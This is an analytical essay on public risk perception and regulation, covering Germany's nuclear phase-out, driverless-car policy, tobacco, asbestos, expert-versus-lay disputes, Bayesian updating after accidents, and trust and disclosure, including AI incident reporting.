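Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months of Fukushima and two more by 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained a model on hourly records to predict how much electricity each power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They estimated that the closures cut nuclear output by 53 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal plants replaced more than half of that, and imports, gas and lignite (brown coal) replaced most of the rest.

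The researchers estimated how much pollution came from burning the extra fuel and how many people that pollution killed, arriving at more than 1,100 deaths a year. A second method, based on readings from air monitors near power plants, found about half the damage, but it counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, some 7.5% of the population.

In 2020 the team put the total cost at $12 billion a year, most of it from deaths, but the published version of the study (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) gives a more cautious range of €3 billion to €8 billion. Estimates of the deaths vary more widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, by Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, estimates 5,800 since 2011, while the campaign group WePlanet claims more than 24,000. Even the lowest estimate of deaths is far above the projected radiation deaths from Fukushima.

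The closures also reduced the risk of a serious accident. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate by the Japan Center for Economic Research, a private think tank, that the Fukushima accident will cost $330 billion to $750 billion over 40 years. If a German accident would cost €500 billion, the closures would have to prevent one every 60 to 170 years to justify their cost of €3–8 billion a year. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had two accidents with very large radioactive releases, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one about every 700 years. On these figures, the closures were worth their cost only if German reactors were at least four times as dangerous as the world average, or if an accident would have cost several times €500 billion. Two accidents are a small sample, but most engineers would expect German reactors to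 be safer than average.

It is less clear that panic caused the exit. Germans had protested against nuclear power since the 1970s, and a government of Social Democrats and Greens had already agreed to close every reactor by about 2022. Angela Merkel's government extended that deadline and then, after Fukushima, returned to something close to the original plan. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans still supported the exit. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, suggests that people can see the danger of a reactor but can't easily trace a death from dirty air to a particular power plant. Germany could also have closed the reactors as promised and avoided many of the deaths by closing coal plants at the same time.

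### Waiting for safer driverless cars

The harm from delay is harder to measure when the technology is new, because nobody can observe what would have happened if it had arrived earlier. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, modelled a policy that allows driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver and compared it with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. They varied how quickly the cars spread and improved, and how safe human drivers became.

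Early release saved more lives in nearly all of these futures in the short term, and in all of them in the long term. The difference sometimes exceeded half a million American lives. A slightly safer car saves a few people each year until a better one is available. Most of the benefit, though, comes from cars improving in the model as they gain experience on the road, so waiting also delays the nearly perfect car.

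The model leaves out the possibility that early crashes turn the public against driverless cars and stop their deployment. A hypothetical region where human drivers kill 100 people a year shows how much this matters. If regulators allow driverless cars now, the cars immediately take over half the driving. They are 10% safer than human drivers for five years and 90% safer after that. If regulators wait, the cars are 90% safer when they arrive. That takes five years if developers can perfect them on test tracks, and ten if developers learn more slowly there. A backlash would keep driverless cars off the road for 15 years.

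| Without public roads, developers need | Lives early release saves if there is no backlash | Lives early release costs if there is a backlash | Chance of backlash at which the policies tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 25 | 450 | 5% |
| 10 years | 250 | 225 | 53% |

Even a 6% chance of a backlash is a reason to delay self-driving cars if they can learn enough on test tracks. But if they learn mainly on the road, regulators should allow them early unless a backlash is more likely than not. Kalra and Groves had good reasons to expect some learning on the road, but nobody has measured how much of it depends on carrying members of the public.

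So far a backlash of that size has not happened. The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco helped to end two companies' programmes, but a third company, Waymo, kept expanding. Its injury record shows far more than the 10% improvement in the RAND model, so the argument about releasing barely safer cars no longer applies to Waymo, at least on city streets.

### Harms that caused too little alarm

Weak reactions have led to far more deaths than any of these strong ones. British factory inspectors reported in 1930 that about a quarter of the asbestos workers they had examined had scarred lungs. Parliament required dust controls in some factories the following year, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. In the 2010s about 2,500 people a year were still dying there of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, often 40 years after breathing the fibres.

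Leaded petrol caused alarm early on. In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after breathing the lead additive, and dozens of others fell ill. New York banned the fuel and the manufacturer suspended sales. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General then found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. The public had reacted to deaths that anyone could trace to a particular building, and the alarm ended when the factories became safer. Everyone else kept breathing lead from exhaust fumes for another half-century. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, mostly because refiners were removing lead from petrol.

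The best count of deaths is for tobacco. Holford, Meza and colleagues (2014) compared American smoking after the Surgeon General's 1964 warning with a projection of earlier trends. They estimated that tobacco control had prevented eight million early deaths by 2012, while smoking had still caused nearly 18 million. The projection is uncertain because some people would have quit without any campaign. But even if it were off by several million, the toll would still be thousands of times larger than that of the extra driving after 2001.

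Psychology only partly explains these delays. Smoking is familiar and voluntary, and its victims die one at a time, all of which tend to reduce dread. But tobacco and asbestos companies also spent decades disputing or hiding the evidence, which misled many people into underreacting.

Medical errors have no such lobby behind them, and few people avoid hospitals because of them. Gigerenzer (2016), in *Fear Of Dread Risks*, cites an estimate that preventable errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, and ranks them well above terrorism as a danger to Americans. People are sensible not to avoid hospitals, but the weak pressure on hospitals to improve is harder to defend.

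### Alarm that brought lasting gains

The sedative thalidomide, which went on sale in West Germany in 1957, caused severe malformations in about 10,000 children around the world. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence. The outcry still revived a stalled bill in Congress, and from 1962 manufacturers had to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs without making them noticeably better. Other economists blamed part of the decline on a shortage of new discoveries, since the decline had begun before the law and also affected other countries. Few people now want to abolish the requirement, but patients who died waiting for a drug are hard to identify.

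After Three Mile Island, American utilities founded an institute to inspect one another's reactors. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. The average reactor's output also rose from 56% of its maximum to about 90%. Some of the later gain in output came from competition in electricity markets, which rewarded owners for keeping their plants running. But emergency shutdowns began falling well before those markets opened, so much of the improvement was probably due to fear of another accident.

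Airlines have the longest record of learning from disasters. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) calculate in *Airline safety* that the worldwide risk of dying on a flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines and navigation would have prevented many deaths without public pressure, but crashes are investigated unusually thoroughly because they horrify people.

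When regulators resist that pressure, the result can be worse. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and killed 189 people. In an internal analysis, the American aviation regulator estimated that the model would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It let the model keep flying while Boeing worked on one, and a second crash killed 157 people the following March.

### Too much alarm or alarm in the wrong places

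Adding up the deaths in these cases would make underreaction look thousands of times worse than overreaction, but tobacco alone would account for that result, and it is on the list because it killed so many people. Cases of overreaction become famous because the original harm was small, and hazards that met a sensible response seldom become case studies. People may also remember an alarm that prevented a disaster as a false alarm, because the disaster never came.

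A fairer test would start with a list of alarms and then ask how they turned out. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried something like this for the European Environment Agency in 2013. They collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and agreed with the critics on only four, including the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976. In most of the others, the risk was real or scientists were still arguing about it. This suggests people are too quick to call alarms false. However, Hansen and Tickner favour precaution, and a real risk can still provoke far too strong a response, as Germany's exit probably did.

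In 1996, Tammy Tengs and John Graham compared 185 American life-saving measures, from medical screening to limits on toxic chemicals. The measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 57,000 lives. Tengs and Graham calculated that the same money could have saved roughly 60,000 more if it had gone to the most cost-effective measures first. Limits on toxic chemicals were often extremely expensive per life saved, while some cheap medical measures reached only a fraction of the people they could have helped.

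The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling objected that most of the environmental rules in the sample had never taken effect, so the study exaggerates how much money Americans were wasting on them. Her objection weakens the evidence for overreaction more than the evidence for neglect, because people were still going without the cheap measures. The record fits a pattern of overreacting to some dangers and underreacting to others better than it fits a general bias towards alarm, and so far the larger losses have come from dangers that people tolerated.

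## Whether the public is mistaken: the dispute over dread as a reason

If societies spend heavily on some dangers and neglect others that kill far more people, one remedy is to take some decisions away from the public and the politicians who answer to it. Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who joined the US Supreme Court in 1994, proposed roughly this in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), and Cass Sunstein defended a similar view in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Their critics accept most of the psychology but deny that it shows the public to be mistaken, because people who dread a nuclear reactor may care about things that a count of expected deaths leaves out.

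### Breyer's and Sunstein's case

In a review of *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, Zubler (1994) describes one of Breyer's examples, a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire. The site was already clean enough for children to eat its dirt on 70 days a year without harm, and another $9.3 million was spent to raise that to 245 days. But the site was a swamp, so no children ate dirt there. Everyone involved also agreed that more than half of the volatile chemicals would evaporate by 2000.

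Breyer also compared how much different rules cost per life saved. A rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 per life, and one on hazardous waste disposal about $4.2 billion. The highest figure in his table is $5.7 trillion, according to another review of the book. A rule that costs $5.7 million and prevents a millionth of a death has that ratio, so the figure doesn't mean anyone spent trillions of dollars. Such figures depend heavily on the estimated risk. If that estimate is a thousand times too low, the true cost per life is a thousandth of the figure given.

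Breyer blamed a vicious circle in which people overestimate a danger and press Congress to act, and Congress passes strict but inconsistent laws. Scientists can't say exactly how dangerous a small dose is, so the agencies' decisions look arbitrary, and people lose trust and demand even stricter laws. Regulators who concentrate on one danger can also overlook the harm they cause elsewhere. He cited sewage rules that would save one life every five years but cause two extra cancer deaths every year by encouraging the burning of waste. He proposed a small group of civil servants with experience in several agencies, who would set priorities for the whole government and have some protection from political pressure.

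At Breyer's confirmation hearings, Senator Joseph Biden called such thinking "presumptuous and elitist". Breyer had already answered this charge in the book, arguing that a single group would replace many scattered decisions with a few policy choices and publish its criteria, so Congress and the public could more easily follow what the government was doing. That is a fair answer if voters can still overrule the group, but the easier it is for them to do so, the less the group is protected from the pressure Breyer wanted to escape.

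Biden also said that Americans know coal dust kills more people than nuclear power but still fear reactors more. Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, an essay on Slovic's work, argues that people often get such facts wrong. In the late 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's health concerns with those of its experts. Radioactive waste and nuclear accidents were among the public's top five, but the experts did not rank them at all. The experts ranked indoor radon high, though it was near the bottom of the public's list. The agency noted with some concern that its policies and budget seemed to follow the public's list.

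Sunstein also cites surveys in which many laypeople agreed that there is no safe level of exposure to a cancer-causing agent, while most toxicologists disagreed. He thinks such answers reflect a belief that things are either safe or dangerous, with nothing in between. The surveys are weaker evidence of public error than they seem, because American regulators have often assumed that any dose of a carcinogen carries some risk. Treating any risk as dangerous is a more serious mistake, because a government that did so would have to remove every trace of every carcinogen, whatever the cost.

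Experts have biases too. Toxicologists in industry were far more optimistic about chemicals than those in government or universities. Sunstein accepts this but points out that the gap between toxicologists and the public was much larger. A reviewer of *Risk and Reason*, another of Sunstein's books, objects that he has to show both that the public is wrong and that the cost-benefit experts are right. Evidence that people misjudge how common botulism is does not show that an agency has correctly estimated the danger of a new pesticide.

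### Slovic's defence of lay judgement

Slovic has long argued that public attitudes to risk contain wisdom as well as error. In his view, laypeople have a richer idea of risk than experts do, because they consider who bears a danger, whether those people chose it and how it could affect later generations. He concludes that experts and the public should respect each other's insights. On this view, telling people the correct number of deaths won't end the disagreement, because they weren't judging the risk by deaths alone.

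Sunstein replies that people don't seem to rank hazards by such values. In one of Slovic's lists of 90 hazards, people ranked smoking ninth and marijuana 85th. Smoking is about as voluntary as marijuana use and hardly more unfair to future generations. A simpler explanation is that people thought tobacco killed many users and marijuana killed few. Pesticides ranked seventh and X-rays 30th, which is also hard to explain by fairness or consent.

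Margolis, in *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*, also rejects the idea that laypeople disagree with experts because they consider more aspects of a risk. He thinks people often notice a danger without noticing what they would lose by removing it. Sunstein repeats one of his examples, the removal of asbestos from New York's schools. Parents demanded the removal even though experts thought the risk was small, then changed their minds when they learned that the schools would have to close for weeks. This shows that parents could weigh the drawbacks once they saw them, but not that their first demand was foolish, since a parent who thinks a small risk can be removed without any drawback should want that done.

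Sunstein suggests testing whether people's ratings of risk follow their own estimates of deaths. If they do, wrong estimates could explain why people disagree with experts. But in Slovic's data, people's ratings departed even from their own estimates, so factual error can't explain the whole disagreement. The rest may still reflect a passing feeling rather than a considered value. When British surveys asked people to divide a safety budget, they gave preventing dreaded deaths much less extra priority than expected.

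Sunstein and Slovic disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Sunstein calls experts who look only at the number of lives "genuinely obtuse", and thinks it reasonable to pay special attention to dangers that are hard to avoid, cause great suffering or fall mainly on children. He wants policy to take account of people's values if those values survive reflection. Slovic does not deny that people make factual mistakes.

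The size of the adjustment matters more than the principle. In an analysis of arsenic in drinking water, the Environmental Protection Agency tried adding 7% to the value of the benefits because people had not chosen the risk and could not control it. If preventing an ordinary death is worth $5 million, the extra 7% raises that to $5.35 million. Breyer's $4.2 billion waste rule would still cost almost 800 times as much. Defending the rule requires either a far larger premium or a reason to think the agency underestimated the danger.

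### Values or blunders

In *Fear of Democracy*, a review of *Laws of Fear*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argue that people's fears express their cultural values, as Kahan's theory of cultural cognition holds. If so, experts who overrule the public's fears also overrule its ideas about how people should live. The experts may know more about death rates, but Kahan points out in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* that they have no special insight into which values the law should express.

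In Kahan's best example, 87% of Americans who opposed more gun control agreed that it would be wrong to stop law-abiding citizens from owning guns for self-protection even if gun control greatly reduced crime. Better crime statistics would not change their minds. Similarly, someone who thinks it is wrong to leave nuclear waste for later generations will not be satisfied by an estimate that those generations will probably find a solution.

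Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality, the ordinary limits of human thinking, rather than an alternative to it. He explained it partly by social influence, since people adopt beliefs from those around them, who may be wrong. He argued that a government should respond to its citizens' values but not to their blunders. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that a real commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing public perceptions in this way, and that worldviews affect experts' assessments too.

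Sunstein has the better argument about factual beliefs. Whether a gun in the house makes a family safer does not depend on anyone's view of honour. A voter who gets the answer wrong may support a law that defeats his own aims, and he is still wrong even if his culture explains the mistake. But most people in Kahan's survey who sided with the gun owners held a view that did not rest on that fact, so correcting beliefs about safety would not have settled what the law should be. They could state their value openly, and legislators could then decide how much loss of life it would justify.

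Kahan doesn't think the law should endorse every value that people express through fear. Some patients demand to know whether their surgeon has HIV while accepting much larger risks from the operation. Their fear is sincere, but part of it may express contempt for people they associate with the disease. Kahan (2005), in *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, suggests that the dry language of costs and benefits may be useful because it hides whose values a law favours and so reduces conflict between cultural groups. He describes himself as "very uncertain and ambivalent" about this defence of Sunstein's programme.

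### Emotions as a source of moral knowledge

In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018), Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that emotions such as sympathy and indignation can help people notice what is morally important about a risk. An engineer who feels uneasy about putting a dangerous plant next to a poor neighbourhood may have recognised an injustice that does not appear in her calculation of expected deaths. Roeser accepts that emotions can be wrong, and thinks people should check them against the facts and against other emotions. For example, sympathy for the residents of another town can correct a selfish wish to have the plant built there.

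Kahan makes a related argument from brain injuries. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients who could still reason but had lost much of their capacity for emotion, and who struggled to act on their own values. Kahan fears that a government that excluded emotion would be impaired in a similar way. This supports giving emotion some role in government decisions, but it doesn't help anyone decide which fears to trust, because emotion can be necessary for good judgment and still be mistaken in a particular case.

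Kahan and his colleagues tested whether emotion merely substitutes for information by asking Americans about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials. About 80% had heard little or nothing about it, but nearly 90% had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Emotion predicted opinions more strongly among people who already knew something about nanotechnology, and among those who received information before answering. If emotion were merely a substitute for information, it should have mattered most to the people who knew least.

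Kahan calls the study suggestive rather than conclusive, and its result has another possible explanation. People who have never heard of nanotechnology may answer almost at random when asked how they feel about it and how risky it is, so the two sets of answers would correlate only weakly. Once people know what the word means, their answers become more consistent, and the correlation rises whether or not emotion helps them perceive anything.

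One way to check a fear is to ask what moral concern lies behind it and whether the person has the same concern about other risks. Someone who says she dreads nuclear waste because it burdens later generations should also worry about the carbon dioxide from coal. If she doesn't, concern for later generations is probably not the main source of her dread, though it is still a good reason to take care with nuclear waste.

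### Consent, fairness and fear

Even if two activities have the same number of expected deaths, there may be good reasons to treat them differently. The most familiar reason is that people agreed to one risk and not the other. A skier accepts a small chance of death because she enjoys skiing, while a family that drinks polluted water gets nothing in return. A careful cost-benefit analysis would already count the skier's enjoyment, but the family also objects that someone else decided to expose them.

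Consent comes in degrees, however. Sunstein suggests asking whether people know about a risk and how hard it would be to avoid, instead of whether it is "voluntary". Nobody has to fly, and many shoppers can buy food grown without pesticides, while many smokers want to stop and can't. The lack of consent also justifies less alarm about new technology than it seems to, since pedestrians never agreed to share the road with drunk drivers any more than with driverless cars.

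Fairness is sometimes a stronger reason than dread to object to a risk. Suppose two plants are each expected to cause one death a year. The first spreads the risk evenly over a million people who all use its electricity, so each has a one-in-a-million chance of dying from it each year. The second puts the whole risk on 1,000 neighbours and sends the electricity elsewhere. Each neighbour faces a one-in-1,000 chance each year, or about one in 20 over 50 years. The neighbours have a serious complaint although the total harm is the same, and they would have it even if the plant were so familiar that nobody dreaded it. The same reasoning applies to people downwind of an old coal plant, who usually attract less attention than the neighbours of a reactor.

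Fear is also a harm in itself. The accident at Three Mile Island caused real psychological stress, whether or not the radiation hurt anyone. If residents would pay to stop worrying about a plant, a government has some reason to count their peace of mind. But an independent inspection might reassure them for much less than closing the plant would cost. If officials counted fear in full, anyone who wanted a technology banned could also strengthen the case by frightening more people. The fear of surgeons with HIV shows that officials should answer some fears without passing a law.

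### What people can learn from one accident

Consent, fairness and fear are reasons to consider more than the number of expected deaths. The fourth reason, information about the future, is used to correct the estimate of that number. How much an accident should change the estimate depends on how much people already know about the technology.

To calculate the effect, start with a prior, which is a description of what someone believes about an unknown quantity before new evidence arrives. Here the unknown quantity is the long-run accident rate. A gamma distribution is a convenient prior because it spreads belief over all possible rates and needs only two numbers. The shape works like a number of accidents already seen, and the exposure works like a number of miles already driven. Dividing the first by the second gives the average estimate. If accidents happen independently and at a constant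 rate, updating the estimate takes only addition:

new estimate = (shape + new accidents) ÷ (exposure + new miles)

For a new technology with a shape of 1 and an exposure of 100 million miles, the starting estimate is one accident per 100 million miles. This estimate is very uncertain, with about a 5% chance that the true rate is more than three times as high. If one accident then happens in the next 10 million miles, the estimate becomes 2 ÷ 110 million, or about 1.8 per 100 million miles, and the chance that the true rate is above three per 100 million miles rises from about 5% to about 16%.

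An old technology with 1,000 accidents in 100 billion miles has the same starting estimate, 1 accident per 100 million miles. After the same accident, its estimate rises only to 1,001 ÷ 100.01 billion, or about 1.001 per 100 million miles. If each technology is about to cover another 10 billion miles, the accident raises the expected number of further accidents from 100 to 182 for the new technology, but leaves it at about 100 for the old one. A person who reacts much more strongly to the new technology's accident is not making a mistake, even if both accidents did identical harm.

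The result depends on the record and on other evidence. The table shows the effect of one accident in 10 million miles in four cases.

| Evidence before the accident | Estimate before, per 100 million miles | Estimate after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technology, weak prior | 1.00 | 1.82 | 82% |
| The same, after a further billion miles without an accident | 0.09 | 0.18 | 98% |
| New technology, strong prior (shape 10, exposure 1 billion) | 1.00 | 1.09 | 9% |
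| Old technology | 1.00 | 1.001 | 0.1% |

The second row shows why long safe exposure should calm people. The accident nearly doubles the estimate, which is important news for engineers, but the new estimate is still less than a fifth of the one people started with. A headline reporting a doubled risk would be accurate but badly misleading. If the alternative has one accident per 100 million miles, giving up the new technology would be a mistake.

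Periods without accidents are also evidence. If the new technology in the first row covers the 10 million miles without an accident, the estimate falls from 1 to about 0.91. Such periods are much more common than accidents, and on average the small falls exactly balance the occasional large rise. Someone who becomes more worried after each accident but never less worried after the months without one will end up too frightened. This mistake is easy to make because uneventful months don't make the news.

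The third row shows that experts and the public can disagree without either being irrational. An engineer who has studied years of reliable tests may start with a strong prior and hardly change her mind after one accident. Someone who hasn't seen the tests, or doesn't trust the company that ran them, starts with a weaker prior, so the same accident changes their mind more, even though both people apply the same formula correctly. Publishing the tests or letting outsiders repeat them would do more to reduce the disagreement than teaching the public about probability.

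The formula also assumes that every accident is equally informative and that the technology never changes. An accident in which a drunk driver hits a parked driverless car is very weak evidence about the car's software. An accident caused by a fault that every car in the fleet shares is stronger evidence than counting it as one accident implies, until the company repairs the fault. The result also depends on what is counted. Three Mile Island would add nothing to a count of deaths, but it added one to a very short list of reactors whose cores had melted.

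An accident is informative because it is surprising, not because it is horrifying, so none of this depends on dread. People who dread a technology may still reach the right conclusion after its first accident, but they are likely to keep worrying even after the evidence favours it.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

Much of the dispute is empirical. Researchers can test whether people know how many deaths a danger causes, whether they still want a rule after learning what it costs and what they would lose, and whether better information about benefits brings laypeople closer to experts, as Margolis expects. Whether Breyer's insulated group would save more lives is also a factual question, but he defended it partly by analogy with the military, another elite organisation with some insulation from politics. He pointed out that Americans have great confidence in the military, but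 confidence in an institution is not evidence that it sets priorities well.

No experiment can settle how much fairness is worth. Suppose a government can afford either a measure that prevents ten deaths scattered across the country or one that prevents eight among the 1,000 neighbours of a waste dump. A survey can show which measure people prefer once they understand both, but not whether they are right to let two more people die for the sake of fairness. Toxicologists have no special authority on that question, but they are better qualified than most people to judge whether the second measure would really prevent eight deaths. If the number is closer to 0.001, few people who care about fairness would still choose to protect the dump's neighbours.

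## What calms or worsens public alarm

Officials who think the public has misjudged a danger usually start by giving people the figures. Firms and governments also apologise, publish data, pay victims and promise to stop if something goes wrong. Some of these measures give people evidence about the danger, while others only soothe them. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the public would have seen anything different if the danger had been greater. Published inspection results are evidence because a badly run plant gets bad results, whereas even the least safe company in the industry can say that safety is its highest priority.

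### Comparing one risk with another

Supporters of nuclear power used to say that living near a reactor for a year is as risky as driving an extra three miles. In *Perception of Risk*, Slovic said this comparison fails because it ignores the ways reactors and cars differ. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) suggested in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* that better death figures may not reduce dread anyway. They reanalysed average ratings of 84 technologies, products and activities, and found that expected deaths predicted perceived risk but hardly predicted dread, although deaths did predict dread when they coded the answers more coarsely. Their data compare different hazards, so the data can't show what happens when people get new figures about one of them.

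In a 1988 manual for the American chemical industry, Covello, Sandman and Slovic were more hopeful about risk comparisons. Its chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* points out that most people know how long three feet is but not how large a lifetime risk of 0.047 is, so a second number for comparison can help. They predicted that people would welcome some comparisons, such as the same risk at two different times, and resent others, such as the risk from a chemical plant with the risk from smoking. For *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990), Roth, Morgan and colleagues had four groups of people judge 14 of the manual's sample statements. The groups' judgements did not correlate with the manual's predictions, and they rated comparisons of unrelated risks fairly well.

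Two of the manual's three authors replied that the test was set in an imagined calm community, and that its comparison of unrelated risks was meant only to give some perspective. In *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (Slovic, Kraus and Covello, 1990) they described a mock trial in which numbers were used more combatively. A company had supplied asbestos insulation to a school, and three years there raised each pupil's chance of dying from asbestos by 0.23 in a million, or one expected death for every 4,300 schools of 1,000 pupils. Some of the 117 jurors also saw a table that put the risk from a daily diet drink at 170 in a million and from peanut butter at 11 in a million. Others saw the table and then heard an expert criticise it.

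| What jurors saw | Jurors | Perceived risk (1–7) | Verdict of guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The asbestos risk alone | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| The risk and the comparisons | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| The risk, the comparisons and the criticism | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The comparisons worked until a critic challenged them. The groups were small, and the differences in verdicts narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance on a two-sided test, but the evidence for a drop in perceived risk is stronger. The critic's argument was sound, so jurors who agreed with her had not misunderstood the table. She said that repairs could release far more fibres than the average suggested, that the children had not chosen the risk, and that accepting one risk does not oblige anyone to accept a smaller one.

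A comparison can show people how large a risk is, but not whether they should put up with it. In *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?*, Sandman (1993) advises managers to ask whether they are trying to clarify the size of the risk or to "show up" their opponents.

### Formats and admitted uncertainty

In October 1995 British officials warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of a dangerous blood clot. The risk had risen from about one in 7,000 women to two in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and Gigerenzer cites an estimate that the scare led to 13,000 extra abortions in England and Wales the following year. Women who heard only that the risk had doubled could not judge whether the increase mattered to them. Plain counts also help professionals. When Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage asked German doctors what a positive screening test meant, 10% of the answers were right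 when the information was given as percentages and 46% when it was given as numbers of people.

Admitting uncertainty does not, on average, reduce trust in officials, although they often leave it out for fear that it will. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experiments and found no overall effect, and 23 of the experiments showed no detectable effect. The wording matters somewhat. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 10,519 people and found that a numerical range slightly lowered trust in a COVID-19 statistic but not in its source. Saying vaguely that the number could be higher or lower reduced trust in both, according to Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*.

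Officials who admit uncertainty lose less trust when their first estimate turns out to be wrong. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, had 328 British adults imagine an official announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. Some read that it was 60% effective, and others that it was between 50% and 70% effective. Both groups trusted the official equally at first. After they read that the best research put the figure nearer 40%, trust fell about a third of a standard deviation further among those who had been given the single figure.

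The confident official had also promised more, saying that the government "will" lift restrictions, while the cautious one said it "may". The cautious official was also less wrong, because 40% is 20 points below the confident official's 60% but only 10 points below the bottom of the cautious official's range. The experiment is therefore better evidence for making weaker promises than for any particular way of expressing doubt. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues found a similar protective effect among 800 people who read that a health authority had wrongly ruled out a side effect.

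### How trust is lost and regained

In 1993 Slovic proposed that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He had asked people how 45 pieces of news about a nuclear plant would change their trust in its managers. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reports a reanalysis of his data in which the average piece of bad news lowered trust by 4.73 on a scale from −7 to 7, and the average piece of good news raised it by 3.07. But nobody had matched the items for importance; the bad news included employees drunk on the job, while the good news included gifts to local charities.

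Trust should often fall faster than it rises, even if people reason perfectly. Suppose an honest operator falsifies records in one inspection period out of 1,000 and a dishonest one in one out of ten. If a resident who thinks there is a 10% chance that the operator is dishonest learns of one falsified record, Bayes' rule raises that chance to about 92%. A clean inspection then lowers it only slightly, because dishonest operators also pass nine times in ten. The resident would need to see about 44 clean inspections in a row to get back to 10%.

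Later studies found that much of the asymmetry between good and bad news came from what people already thought of the industry. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 Britons about genetically modified food. Those with clear opinions interpreted both kinds of news to fit them, and bad news had a stronger effect mainly among the undecided. Eiser and White described the same events as happening in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively. Bad news had more effect than good news when the industry was nuclear, but less when it was pharmaceutical.

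Good news about a standing policy, such as careful training, raised trust more than good news about a single event. A company that wants people's trust probably gains more from committing to a lasting policy than from publicizing a single good deed.

Educating people about a risk may not make up for a lack of trust. A well-known study from 2000 found that trust in the authorities affected people's views of a risk only when they felt they knew little about it. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with 1,070 people and 33 risks in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, and their results contradicted the original. Their exploratory analyses suggest that trust matters more to people who feel they have too little control.

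### Admitting fault

Eiser and White's experiments also compared mistakes that managers admitted with mistakes they hid. Trust fell heavily when participants learned that a nuclear plant's managers had missed a danger and covered it up. It fell much less when the managers openly admitted they had been wrong to ignore a corroding tank, even though the tank had leaked poison. An openly announced false alarm even raised trust. These results are preliminary and come from small samples, but they fit what happened to Cruise, which lost its permits after regulators accused it of hiding part of a crash.

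The participants knew about every cover-up, though, while a manager who is thinking of hiding a mistake hopes nobody will find out. If a discovered cover-up destroys three times as much trust as a confession, hiding the mistake still loses less trust on average whenever the chance of discovery is below one in three. Advice to be honest will not change that incentive, but an inspector with access to the records can, by making discovery more likely.

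An apology has to accept responsibility to do much good. In 2003 the legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt asked 145 people to imagine that a cyclist had injured them and was offering a settlement. With no apology, 52% were inclined to accept. That rose to 73% when the cyclist took the blame, but fell to 35% when he only expressed sympathy. Air Canada also stopped short of taking the blame after its website chatbot misinformed a bereaved customer about fares. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) recounts that the airline admitted the chatbot's words were misleading but refused the refund. It also argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

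Hospitals provide evidence from real disputes. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began disclosing errors, apologising and offering compensation, new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters. There was no comparison group, and claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. The apologies may not have caused most of the drop, because the hospitals also offered money and investigated what had gone wrong.

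### Investigators and disclosure rules

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Uber crash in Tempe, is independent of the agencies that regulate transport. It can recommend changes but not order them, and American courts may not use its conclusions as evidence in damages suits, which gives witnesses less reason to be guarded. It is not fully independent of industry, because manufacturers and airlines supply experts to its investigations. There is little direct evidence that such investigations calm the public. Their clearest benefits are finding faults and making cover-ups riskier.

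AI companies face much weaker disclosure rules. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told American investors. In half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not disclose it in its next filing. Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. These omissions are unsurprising, since the law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, but they leave the public dependent on journalists and victims for information.

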